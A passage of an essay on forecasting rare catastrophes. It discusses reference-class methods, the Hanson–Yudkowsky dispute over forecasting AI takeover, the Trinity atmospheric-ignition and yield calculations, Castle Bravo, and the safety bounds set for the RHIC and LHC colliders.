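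Here is an example with invented numbers. Biologists have records of many kinds of animals that people introduced to islands, and on average 10 percent of introductions wiped out a native bird species. They have records of only two mongoose introductions, one of which wiped out a bird species. That gives a rate of 50 percent, which is hard to believe on two cases, but using the 10 percent average for all animals would ignore the mongoose record.

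Partial pooling adds m imaginary introductions to the real ones and assumes that they caused extinctions at the average rate p. If k of n real introductions wiped out a bird, the estimate is (k + mp)/(n + m). Laplace's rule is the special case where m is 2 and p is one half, but here both numbers come from records of other animals. If the true rates for different kinds of animals have a standard deviation of s, then m = p(1−p)/s² − 1.

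| Spread of rates between kinds of animals (s) | Imaginary introductions (m) | Estimate for mongooses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 35 | 12% |
| 10 percentage points | 8 | 18% |
| 20 percentage points | 1.25 | 35% |

With 200 mongoose introductions and 100 extinctions, the middle row would give 48 percent, because a large class hardly needs its neighbours.

The method assumes that, before seeing the counts, nobody had a reason to think mongooses more dangerous than the other animals, but a biologist who knows that mongooses eat eggs has one. Freitas-Groff cites research on islands in which each introduced mammal predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores did not raise it. Pulling a predator's estimate toward an average that includes herbivores such as goats would therefore make it less accurate.

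Partial pooling has a more basic limit for AI takeover, where n is zero. The formula then gives p for any m, and p is the average of the related classes, so the forecaster still has to decide which classes are related. Freitas-Groff's division by eight is an extreme case of this, since it treats humans as an ordinary great ape.

### Rating how similar past cases are

When the past cases are few and different from one another, forecasters can weight each by its similarity to the new one. Suppose a mediator thinks of three past border disputes and rates their similarity to a current one at 8, 5 and 2 out of 10. If only the first ended in compromise, the weighted chance of compromise is 8/15, or 53 percent, compared with 33 percent if each counts equally. (These numbers are also invented.)

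Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested a procedure of this kind. Experts listed situations similar to a conflict, rated the similarity of each, and matched its outcome to a possible outcome of the conflict. An administrator then derived the forecast, which kept the experts from adjusting it to fit their hunches. Across eight conflicts, 46 percent of these forecasts were right, against 32 percent for experts using unaided judgment. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, an account of related work by the same two researchers, gives 28 percent for random guessing and 29 percent for students.

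Experts who could think of at least two analogies, and who had direct experience of the closest one, were right 60 percent of the time. Some of their advantage may come from what they knew rather than from the procedure. Working together did not improve accuracy. The test covered only eight conflicts, but the results suggest that even a few imperfect cases can help if people compare them systematically. The results are less encouraging for forecasting AI takeover, because nobody has direct experience of anything very close to it.

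### Reference class tennis

The economist Robin Hanson has used a class of four events to forecast the effects of advanced AI. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he treats history as a series of abrupt transitions to faster growth. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and that of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. From this pattern, he projected that the next era's economy would double every week or two. He also warned that people would make excuses for treating the next transition as an exception to the outside view.

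Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, objected to that warning in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He accepts the outside view for students' homework. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they had on earlier assignments. The next essay resembles the past ones as closely as they resemble each other, like another ball drawn from the same barrel. Brains, hunting, farming and industry don't resemble one another nearly that closely, so he thinks the outside view's success with essays doesn't justify ignoring other arguments about AI.

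Yudkowsky calls arguing over which class to use "reference class tennis". One writer had classed the arrival of transformative AI with beliefs in a coming new world, which have always been false. Hanson grouped it with the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky says that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design. Each class supports what its author already expected, and whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that it resembled their class. He prefers to reason about causes and accept vague predictions. In *The Weak Inside View*, for example, he predicts a large speedup in progress this way, without giving a date or a rate.

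Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion, and had spent far more effort on other arguments about AI than on this projection. He sees inside and outside views as lying on a continuum. Outside views use categories close to what can be observed directly, such as growth rates, while inside views use more theoretical categories and longer chains of inference. He asked for the track record of forecasts that rely on ideas like "intelligence" and "self-improving". The request is fair, because causal stories about new technologies have often been wrong, but forecasting from a pattern in four growth rates has no track record either.

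Holtz objects in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies* that human history contains just two such transitions, too few to establish a series. Ege Erdil replies that a forecaster can't assume that present growth will continue forever either, so any forecast needs some model. That is right, but it justifies using the growth class only as one model among several, with a wide range of outcomes. It doesn't justify forecasting a doubling time of one or two weeks.

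Kokotajlo's essay on the term "outside view" opens with someone saying that people can only use the outside view to understand an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI abilities), because nobody has seen one. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would work much better after many takeoffs. He wants people to drop the term and name the method they are using. People describe one well-known model of AI timelines as both an inside and an outside view, which he takes as evidence of confusion. Some readers still find the terms useful for separating arguments about patterns from arguments about mechanisms, which seems reasonable.

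The dispute resumed as AI improved. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a 2025 essay, argues that historical base rates for what one person can achieve stopped applying once AI could draft a paper or prove a lemma in an afternoon. This may well be true, but deciding that a reference class no longer applies takes as much theory as choosing one, and the essay's conclusion depends on a view about what limits people's achievements.

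Freitas-Groff agrees with Yudkowsky that a reference class shouldn't end a discussion, and offers his own as a place to start. He also thinks the tennis objection is overstated, because some classes are more plausible than others and the spread of their rates indicates a reasonable range. That spread is less informative than he suggests, because it depends on which classes he happened to think of, and adding more could widen or narrow it. His better argument is that the exercise shows what a person must believe to reach a given number. The megafauna extinctions are his only class that points to a chance of extinction well above 50%, so someone who believes the chance is that high either relies on that comparison or has a causal argument beyond the classes.

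Each comparison depends on a theory of what makes AI dangerous. A forecaster who compares AI with the first humans assumes that a gap in ability causes most of the damage. One who compares it with earlier inventions assumes that people can correct a technology after its first accidents, and one who compares it with asteroids assumes that the main obstacle to extinction is the difficulty of killing everyone. Forecasters can sometimes test these assumptions against the cases. For instance, if any large gap in ability were enough, chimpanzees should have driven many less intelligent animals to extinction. They haven't, so a forecaster who compares AI with humans needs to identify what humans had that chimpanzees lacked, and whether AI systems have it.

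## Calculating from theory: the first nuclear tests

A forecaster with a good enough theory of what causes an event does not need a reference class. The physicists who built the first atomic bombs used theory to forecast whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere on fire and how powerful the explosion would be. They were right that the atmosphere would not ignite, but most of them badly underestimated the power of the explosion.

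### The fear of igniting the air

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the surrounding air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made nearby nitrogen fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

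J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train east to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. They concluded that they would need further experiments to rule out a runaway reaction, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, was never worried. He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. In a 1991 interview reproduced in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed with him. He also recalled that the group had overestimated how easily a bomb would ignite liquid deuterium (heavy hydrogen), which turned out to be very difficult. Their understanding of fusion was therefore far from complete in 1942.

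The detailed calculation that survives is a Los Alamos report, LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They finished it in August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but historians know of it only from references in other documents. It is therefore unclear how much of the 1946 argument the physicists had worked out before the test. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July their conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. (He was arguing that the hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to exaggerate the contrast.)

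### Comparing the energy gained with the energy lost

A fire spreads only if each new patch of fuel gains more heat than it loses. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller applied the same condition to air. They calculated how much energy fusion would produce in very hot air and how much the air would lose as radiation. Where they were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller began by choosing the most dangerous reaction, the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei. Oxygen and the other nuclei in air are more stable than nitrogen and would release little energy. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse in several ways, one of which produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). They assumed that every fusion would release this much, although most of the alternatives release less. One releases more, but it is rare,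 and the gamma rays that carry its energy would escape through the air.

They also needed to know how often nitrogen nuclei fuse when they meet. Physicists express this as a cross section, the target area that one nucleus presents to another, measured in barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Nobody had measured it for nitrogen fusion. The three physicists used 2 barns, roughly the area implied by the size of the nuclei, which assumes that nuclei fuse whenever they touch. But nuclei are all positively charged and repel each other, so slow ones rarely get close enough to fuse. They therefore did the calculation twice, once with 2 barns at every speed and once with a cross section that shrinks at low speeds, as quantum theory predicts.

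The energy that fusion gives each nucleus per second is

½ × n × σ × v × 17.7 MeV,

where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section and v is the average speed at which nuclei approach each other. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei. Physicists also state very high temperatures in MeV, and 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees. At that temperature, nuclei approach each other at about 19,000 kilometres per second, and the formula gives a gain of about 1.3 MeV per nucleus every microsecond.

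The air loses energy through its electrons. Collisions with hot nuclei speed the electrons up, and fast electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past a nucleus. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. The physicists found the rate of loss by working out how hot the electrons would become before they radiated energy as fast as they received it.

The loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". It was in the thousands at lower temperatures but fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 near 10 MeV. At that temperature the air would lose roughly 2.1 MeV per nucleus every microsecond and gain 1.3.

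They also considered the hydrogen in the steam that an explosion at sea would throw up, and the chance that particles from the first fusions would react with fresh nitrogen. Neither added enough energy to matter.

### How much air a bomb would have to heat

A safety factor of 1.6 would be uncomfortably small if a bomb could heat the air to 10 MeV. To sustain the reaction, the bomb would also have to heat a sphere of air with a radius of at least about 57 metres. An alpha particle from nitrogen fusion travels about that far through air before it stops, so most alpha particles would escape from a smaller region and carry their energy away.

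Such a sphere contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each has an average energy of 15 MeV, which makes 6 × 10³² MeV in total, and the electrons raise this to about 7.5 × 10³². Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV. A bomb would have to split 1.5 million kilograms even if all its energy heated the air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought at most 1 percent of the energy would do so, which raises the requirement to 150 million kilograms. The Trinity bomb split about 1.4 kilograms, so it fell short by a factor of about 100 million.

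This second barrier is weaker against hydrogen bombs. Less of their energy turns into radiation, so the 1 percent limit doesn't apply. Nitrogen can also fuse into oxygen and carbon, and these nuclei would stop within about 7 metres. A sphere of that radius contains about 540 times less air. The argument against ignition by a very large hydrogen bomb therefore depended mainly on radiation losses. The oxygen and carbon reaction releases less energy than the one that produces magnesium, so its safety factor is higher. The physicists also left a further loss out of the ratio. X-rays leaving a large enough region would hit fast electrons and carry off still more energy, which would stop the reaction once it had spread a few hundred metres.

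The three physicists noted that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination.

### Why the calculation gives no probability

LA-602 is a bounding argument, which makes every doubtful assumption in the dangerous direction and tests whether the event still fails to occur. If the assumed gain is an upper limit on the true gain, the assumed loss is a lower limit on the true loss, and the assumed loss exceeds the assumed gain, then the true loss must exceed the true gain. The physicists only needed the cross section for nitrogen fusion to be below 3.2 barns and didn't need its actual value, since the gain is proportional to the cross section and would have to grow by a factor of 1.6 to match the loss.

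A safety factor of 1.6 can't be converted into a probability without further assumptions. Suppose two hypothetical physicists in 1946 both guessed that the cross section was 1 barn, and that each one's uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the first thought there was a 16 percent chance that the cross section was above 2 barns, the chance that it was above 3.2 barns would be about 5 percent. If the second was more confident and gave a 16 percent chance to anything above 1.2 barns, the chance of exceeding 3.2 barns would be about 1 in 11 billion. The two physicists have the same safety factor and disagree only about how well they know the cross section. The chance of catastrophe would be lower than either figure, because the bomb would also have to heat the air to 10 MeV.

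A bounding argument also covers only the processes that its authors thought of, and choosing cautious numbers cannot make up for a process they left out. On their last page, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller conceded that some more complicated kind of burning might conceivably sustain itself. They called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1946, before the first underwater nuclear test, the physicist Percy Bridgman similarly doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what might happen so far beyond past experience, though Bridgman, a Nobel laureate, admitted to knowing little nuclear physics.

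### Compton's three in a million

A precise probability is nevertheless attached to this story. In 1959, the novelist Pearl S. Buck wrote a magazine feature about a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and calculation showed that it was slightly less. (Horgan's article gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller and seems to be a slip.)

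No known calculation produces this figure. Kent notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that nobody could derive such a figure from the 1946 report. Bethe rejected the figure repeatedly. In a letter published in 1976, he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. When Kent contacted him through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large".

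Different people are at fault in each of those explanations. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he apparently never corrected an article that made him look willing to risk everyone's lives. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's much better ones, which might explain why Compton kept worrying.

Bethe was right that the physics gave no such number. But the calculation rules out ignition only if it is correct, and a careful person could assign a small probability to a mistake in it. That probability would be a judgment about how reliable the argument is, and couldn't be derived from the argument itself. Compton may have had something like this in mind, but there is no evidence that he did.

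At least one senior figure at the test still had some doubt. James Conant, a chemist who helped oversee the bomb project, had expected a quick flash. In his *Notes on the “Trinity” Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*, written the next day, he recalled that the light seemed to last for seconds and that his immediate thought was that the atmosphere had ignited.

### Later checks

Later experiments supplied some of the evidence that the 1946 report lacked. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen fuse. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke add that nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees, a temperature at which nitrogen fusion is very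 unlikely.

The development of the hydrogen bomb also made an accidental fusion reaction in ordinary air seem much less plausible. Deuterium fuses at much lower temperatures than nitrogen, yet weapon designers needed a special two-stage device to ignite it on purpose.

In 1975 H. C. Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the fear in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, repeating Compton's figure. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory published a more general analysis in 1979. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation under any circumstances. They also calculated that an explosion of 20 million megatons could ignite the oceans if they contained twenty times as much deuterium as they do. The largest bomb ever tested, which the Soviet Union exploded in 1961, released 50 megatons, or 400,000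 times less. The calculation is more informative than a statement that ignition is impossible, because it shows how wrong the assumptions would have to be.

### Forecasting Trinity's yield

The physicists also had to predict the bomb's yield, the energy its explosion would release, in equivalent tons of TNT. Splitting a kilogram of plutonium releases as much energy as 18.2 kilotons of TNT, and the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms. If every plutonium nucleus had split, the core would have yielded about 109 kilotons.

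Only a small share of the nuclei split, because the energy from the first fissions blows the core apart and ends the chain reaction. The number of fissions grows exponentially until then, so the yield is very sensitive to timing. If the core blows apart one doubling too early, the yield falls by half. A forecaster therefore needs to know how tightly the surrounding explosives will squeeze the core, how fast the reaction will grow and how quickly the core will expand.

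Bethe and Richard Feynman derived a simple yield formula in 1943. It applied to a bare sphere of uniform density, according to *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021), but the real bomb had a heavy uranium shell, or tamper, around its core. Los Alamos also simulated implosions on punched-card machines, supplemented by hand calculations. It finished eight of these simulations by the end of 1944 and seventeen in 1945, according to *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021). The results helped to persuade the laboratory to abandon a hollow core, which might not have collapsed evenly, in favour of a solid one, which worked.

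It was much less successful at predicting the yield. According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, the official "most probable" figure on 10 July 1945, six days before the test, was 4,000 tons. Scientists also ran a betting pool. Atomic Archive gives the guesses of Teller and of Isidor Rabi, a consultant to the project, and Science Musings (1992) gives Bethe's. An interview in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* gives the guess of George Kistiakowsky, who led the work on explosives. Conant recorded a figure but never entered the pool. The last column below uses a measured yield of 24.8 kilotons.

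| Forecaster | Forecast (tons of TNT) | Measured yield ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Teller | 45,000 | 0.55 |
| Rabi | 18,000 | 1.4 |
| Bethe | 8,000 | 3.1 |
| Conant | 4,400 | 5.6 |
| Official figure | 4,000 | 6.2 |
| Kistiakowsky | 1,000 | 25 |
| Oppenheimer | 200 or 300 (accounts differ) | 83 to 124 |

Rabi won the pool, but he chose 18,000 tons only because others had taken all the low numbers before he arrived. Some of the guesses may have been half joking, so the official figures are better evidence of what the laboratory expected. The staff planned the test for yields of 100 to 10,000 tons and made safety provisions for up to 20,000. The explosion exceeded both limits. Conant reported that people at the northern shelter left in a hurry when their radiation meter went off the scale.

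Much of the pessimism probably came from doubt that the bomb would work at all. Kistiakowsky bet Oppenheimer several hundred dollars against ten that the explosives would work, but he had no confidence in the physicists' yield calculations. Two days before Trinity, a trial implosion without plutonium seemed to show that the bomb would fail. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* recounts that Bethe then rechecked the data and concluded that the bomb would probably succeed.

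A forecast of a bomb's yield is more useful if it gives the chance of failure and the yield if the bomb works, rather than a single average. Suppose a forecaster thinks a bomb has a 70 percent chance of a yield of 20,000 tons of TNT and a 30 percent chance of failing completely. The average is 14,000 tons, which the forecaster doesn't expect in either case. Anyone planning for safety needs to know that the explosion could be larger than that.

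### Measuring what Trinity released

Even the actual yield took a long time to establish. Fermi made the first estimate by dropping scraps of paper as the blast wave passed. They moved about two and a half metres, so he inferred a yield of 10 kilotons. *Fermi at Trinity* (2021) explains that this was a lower bound, because it left out energy the fireball radiated away.

Chemists at Los Alamos then compared the leftover plutonium in debris with the products of fission and got about 18 kilotons. The US government later settled on 21. Both figures relied on measurements from 1945, which varied by about 20 percent from sample to sample. In *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021) analysed thirteen pieces of trinitite, the glass that formed when the explosion melted desert sand. The most useful fission products had decayed long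 ago, but modern instruments could detect the stable atoms they had turned into. The new estimate was 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2.

More recently, Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, measured gamma rays from four purchased pieces of trinitite and calculated a much lower yield of 9.1 kilotons, give or take 4.5. They attribute this yield to the plutonium core alone. An earlier analysis had assigned about 14.5 of the official 21 kilotons to the core and the rest to the uranium tamper. Norman and colleagues assumed that caesium and plutonium had ended up in the trinitite in equal proportions, although caesium is more volatile, and they say this makes their result an underestimate. They still treat 21 kilotons as the established total, so their study is not a reason to reject the 2021 value.

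Their calculation shows how much theory can go into a measurement. Most caesium-137 forms only after other fission products decay, and Norman and colleagues argued that the glass solidified too soon to capture this later caesium. They therefore counted only the caesium that fission produces directly, which appears in 0.69 percent of fissions. If they had used the 6.36 percent figure for all caesium-137, the same samples would have given an estimate of only about 1 kiloton.

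### Castle Bravo

By 1954, American weapon designers had nearly nine more years of experience, data from dozens of nuclear tests and better computers. On 1 March they detonated a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15 megatons, 2.1 to 2.5 times the forecast. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

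The usual explanation is that the designers misjudged the bomb's lithium fuel. Lithium has two stable forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. A neutron that hits lithium-6 can produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. On this account, the designers did not realize that fast neutrons also make tritium from lithium-7, so the bomb had much more usable fuel than they thought.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. They agree that physicists knew little about lithium-7 before the test. A paper published on the day of the explosion put the cross section for one tritium-producing reaction at 50 thousandths of a barn, about a seventh of the modern value. By July, Los Alamos had raised its estimate more than sixfold, to 325 thousandths, which is close to today's figure. The explanation sounds convincing because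 of this timing, and it appears in the laboratory's own documents as well as in popular histories.

But when Bates and Chadwick simulated the explosion with modern Los Alamos software, the lithium-7 reactions did not contribute very significantly to the yield. Colleagues at Livermore checked this independently at their request and got similar results with Livermore's own software, which makes a simple programming error unlikely. Bates and Chadwick don't state what share of the yield came from lithium-7, so readers can't judge how much the old explanation could still account for. They speculate that the original calculations may have misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure and temperature, but they think the real reason may never be fully understood.

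This makes the failure more troubling for forecasters. If one bad input had caused the error, they could replace it and trust the rest of the model. But if nobody knows the cause, the model may match later tests only because designers adjusted it until it fitted.

### Why the bound held when the yield forecasts failed

Many of the same people worked on ignition and on yields, using much of the same physics. They correctly concluded that the air would not burn, but their yield forecasts were off by a factor of about six at Trinity and up to 2.5 at Castle Bravo. This is partly because the ignition question had only two possible answers. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could be wrong about every quantity in their calculation and still reach the right conclusion, provided that their errors exaggerated the danger. With a yield forecast, errors in either direction cause problems. A designer who overestimates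 the yield gets a weaker weapon than planned, and one who underestimates it may put people in the path of fallout.

The safety factor of 1.6 would not have been enough protection by itself. The designers of Castle Bravo underestimated its yield by a factor of 2.5. If the three physicists had used their best guesses throughout and underestimated the energy gained by as much, the true ratio of loss to gain would have been 0.64, and very hot air could have gained energy faster than it lost it. They avoided this risk by using high values for the cross section and the energy of each fusion. The energy needed to heat the air gave further protection, because a bomb that falls short of it by a factor of 100 million would still fall short by a factor of 40 million if its yield were 2.5 times the forecast.

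Bounding arguments can be useless for other questions. Before Trinity, a cautious planner could have assumed that every nucleus in the core and the 120-kilogram tamper would split, which gives a maximum yield of about 2,300 kilotons. That bound was correct, but it was about ninety times the actual yield and would have been little help in deciding where to put the shelters. For ignition, even the exaggerated energy gain was below the energy loss, so the physicists didn't need an accurate estimate. They could bound the gain because the size of a nucleus limits how often it can collide with others, and the energy stored in it limits how much each fusion can release. A forecaster who can't find limits like these has to rely on best guesses.

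## Evidence from natural experiments and from our own survival

Sometimes what people are about to do for the first time has been happening in nature for billions of years. A forecaster who has no human cases to study can then use the natural events as the reference class and check whether any of them ended badly. Physicists have argued this way about the safety of particle colliders, which smash atomic nuclei or smaller particles together.

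### Cosmic rays as a natural collider

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to collide gold nuclei at record energies in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that the collisions might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract and absorb a nucleus, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and repeat the process until it had consumed the Earth.

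Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, to review the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* lists four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to do harm, they would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The physicists thought each condition unlikely. By one generous estimate, the chance that RHIC would ever make such a strangelet was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. But they could not determine from the theory of quarks whether strange matter is stable, so they also looked for evidence in space.

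Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are nuclei as heavy as iron. They strike iron in the Moon's soil because the Moon has no atmosphere to shield it. Over five billion years, about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have occurred there at energies like those of Brookhaven's older accelerator, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

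The comparison needs a correction for speed. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would plough into the lunar soil and probably break up before it stopped, so Jaffe and colleagues counted only one lunar collision in a million. That leaves 10²². If the chance of disaster per collision is below 1 in 10²², the chance over RHIC's lifetime is below 2 × 10¹¹/10²², or 2 × 10⁻¹¹. They repeated the calculation for collisions that resembled RHIC's more closely:

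| Collisions on the Moon | Number in five billion years | Upper bound on the risk from RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10²⁸ | 1 in 50 billion |
| Gold on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10²³ | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 (no reassurance) |

The reference class problem arises here too, because fewer cases are available when the match has to be closer. Jaffe and colleagues took the top row most seriously because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies and that iron is heavy enough. Even their evidence from the Moon therefore depends on theory.

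In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) were more worried about speed. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. If collisions made strangelets only in this way, those made by cosmic rays hitting the Moon would all move too fast to survive, and the Moon would provide no evidence. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars, and a single one could make a star explode.

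If p is the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet, they calculated that an average star would contain 10¹⁶ × p of them. A galaxy of 25 billion stars would then lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year. Such a galaxy has at most about five supernovae per thousand years, and they assumed astronomers would have noticed a 50 percent increase. This puts p below 10⁻¹⁹ and the risk from ten years of RHIC below 1 in 50 million.

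This argument fails if strangelets last long enough to do harm on Earth but decay within the millions of years it takes a star to form. For both arguments to fail, strangelets would have to be short-lived and emerge only at rest. Jaffe and colleagues found this contrived, but they conceded that observation alone could not provide a wholly satisfactory limit.

### Kent's objections

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent argues that these bounds were much less reassuring than the physicists had suggested. A bound only limits how high the risk could be. The risk is zero if current theory is correct, but the evidence from the Moon and stars can't distinguish zero from a risk just below the bound.

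The bounds are also looser than they look. Jaffe and colleagues set theirs at the level where the Moon would have met one dangerous strangelet on average, which would still have left it a 37 percent chance of surviving. To meet the 5 percent standard behind the rule of three, they would have to triple each bound. Neither group said how confident it was in its assumptions about how strangelets form, move and decay. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound.

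Kent then multiplied the bounds by the six billion people alive at the time. A risk of 1 in 50 million means 120 expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 means 60,000. He doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. British policy on nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly risk of accidents that might kill a handful of people below one in a million. Kent calculated that the same standard would require a yearly risk below 10⁻¹⁵ for an accident that killed everyone, even without counting future generations.

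This multiplication is a normal way to compare a small chance of a large loss with a certain smaller one, though De Rújula called it "absurd". Some of the physicists' statements were harder to defend. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years, although their bound allowed a high chance that it would destroy the Earth within that time. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers dropped the phrase after Kent objected.

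The 120 deaths are an upper limit rather than a forecast. The evidence from stars allows no more than that if its assumptions hold, and anyone who also trusts the theory should expect far fewer. Kent shows that the bounds were inadequate by themselves, not that RHIC was dangerous. He adds that a forecaster can't simply multiply the reassurance from the theory by the reassurance from the bounds, because a mistake in the theory might also undermine the bounds.

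### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised fears of microscopic black holes. Ordinary gravity is far too weak for the LHC to make any, but some theories with extra dimensions of space allow it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) criticises the repeated changes to the safety case. Physicists' reassurances from 1999 proved substantially mistaken, and a 2003 CERN report relied on Hawking radiation, a process that should make tiny black holes evaporate almost at once. Physicists widely accept Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed it directly.

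Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore asked what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. Cosmic rays would have made them too, and electrically charged ones would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which still exist. But neutral ones made by cosmic rays would fly straight through, whereas some made by a collider might be slow enough to stay. To address this weakness, which the Moon argument shares, they looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast, neutral black holes.

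In the theories Giddings and Mangano considered, gravity is unusually strong below a certain distance. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth was destroyed. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that are over a billion years old. Together, these ranges cover every possible distance. Like the physicists who studied atmospheric ignition, Giddings and Mangano used a bounding argument, assuming the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in stars.

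The LHC also required a new assessment of the strangelet risk, because a more powerful collider has fewer natural counterparts. Dar and colleagues had calculated that their argument from stars would be about 50,000 times weaker for the LHC, which raises their figure from 1 in 50 million to roughly 1 in 1,000. By 2008, however, RHIC had been running for years. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, report that copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, had behaved much like gold in RHIC's collisions. The particles that emerged also had a spread of speeds at least as wide as the Moon argument assumed. Both findings strengthen the case for using iron on the Moon as a stand-in for gold at RHIC. The measurements also matched a simple model of a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees, in which a strangelet would be extremely unlikely to form.

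Four of that review's five authors worked at CERN, although Kent had asked for experts with no stake in the experiments. Ellis later called the outcome of the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion", according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. These are good reasons for outsiders to check the argument, but they don't change the ages of the white dwarfs it relies on. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) has since extended the analysis to a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy.

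### When nobody could record the outcome

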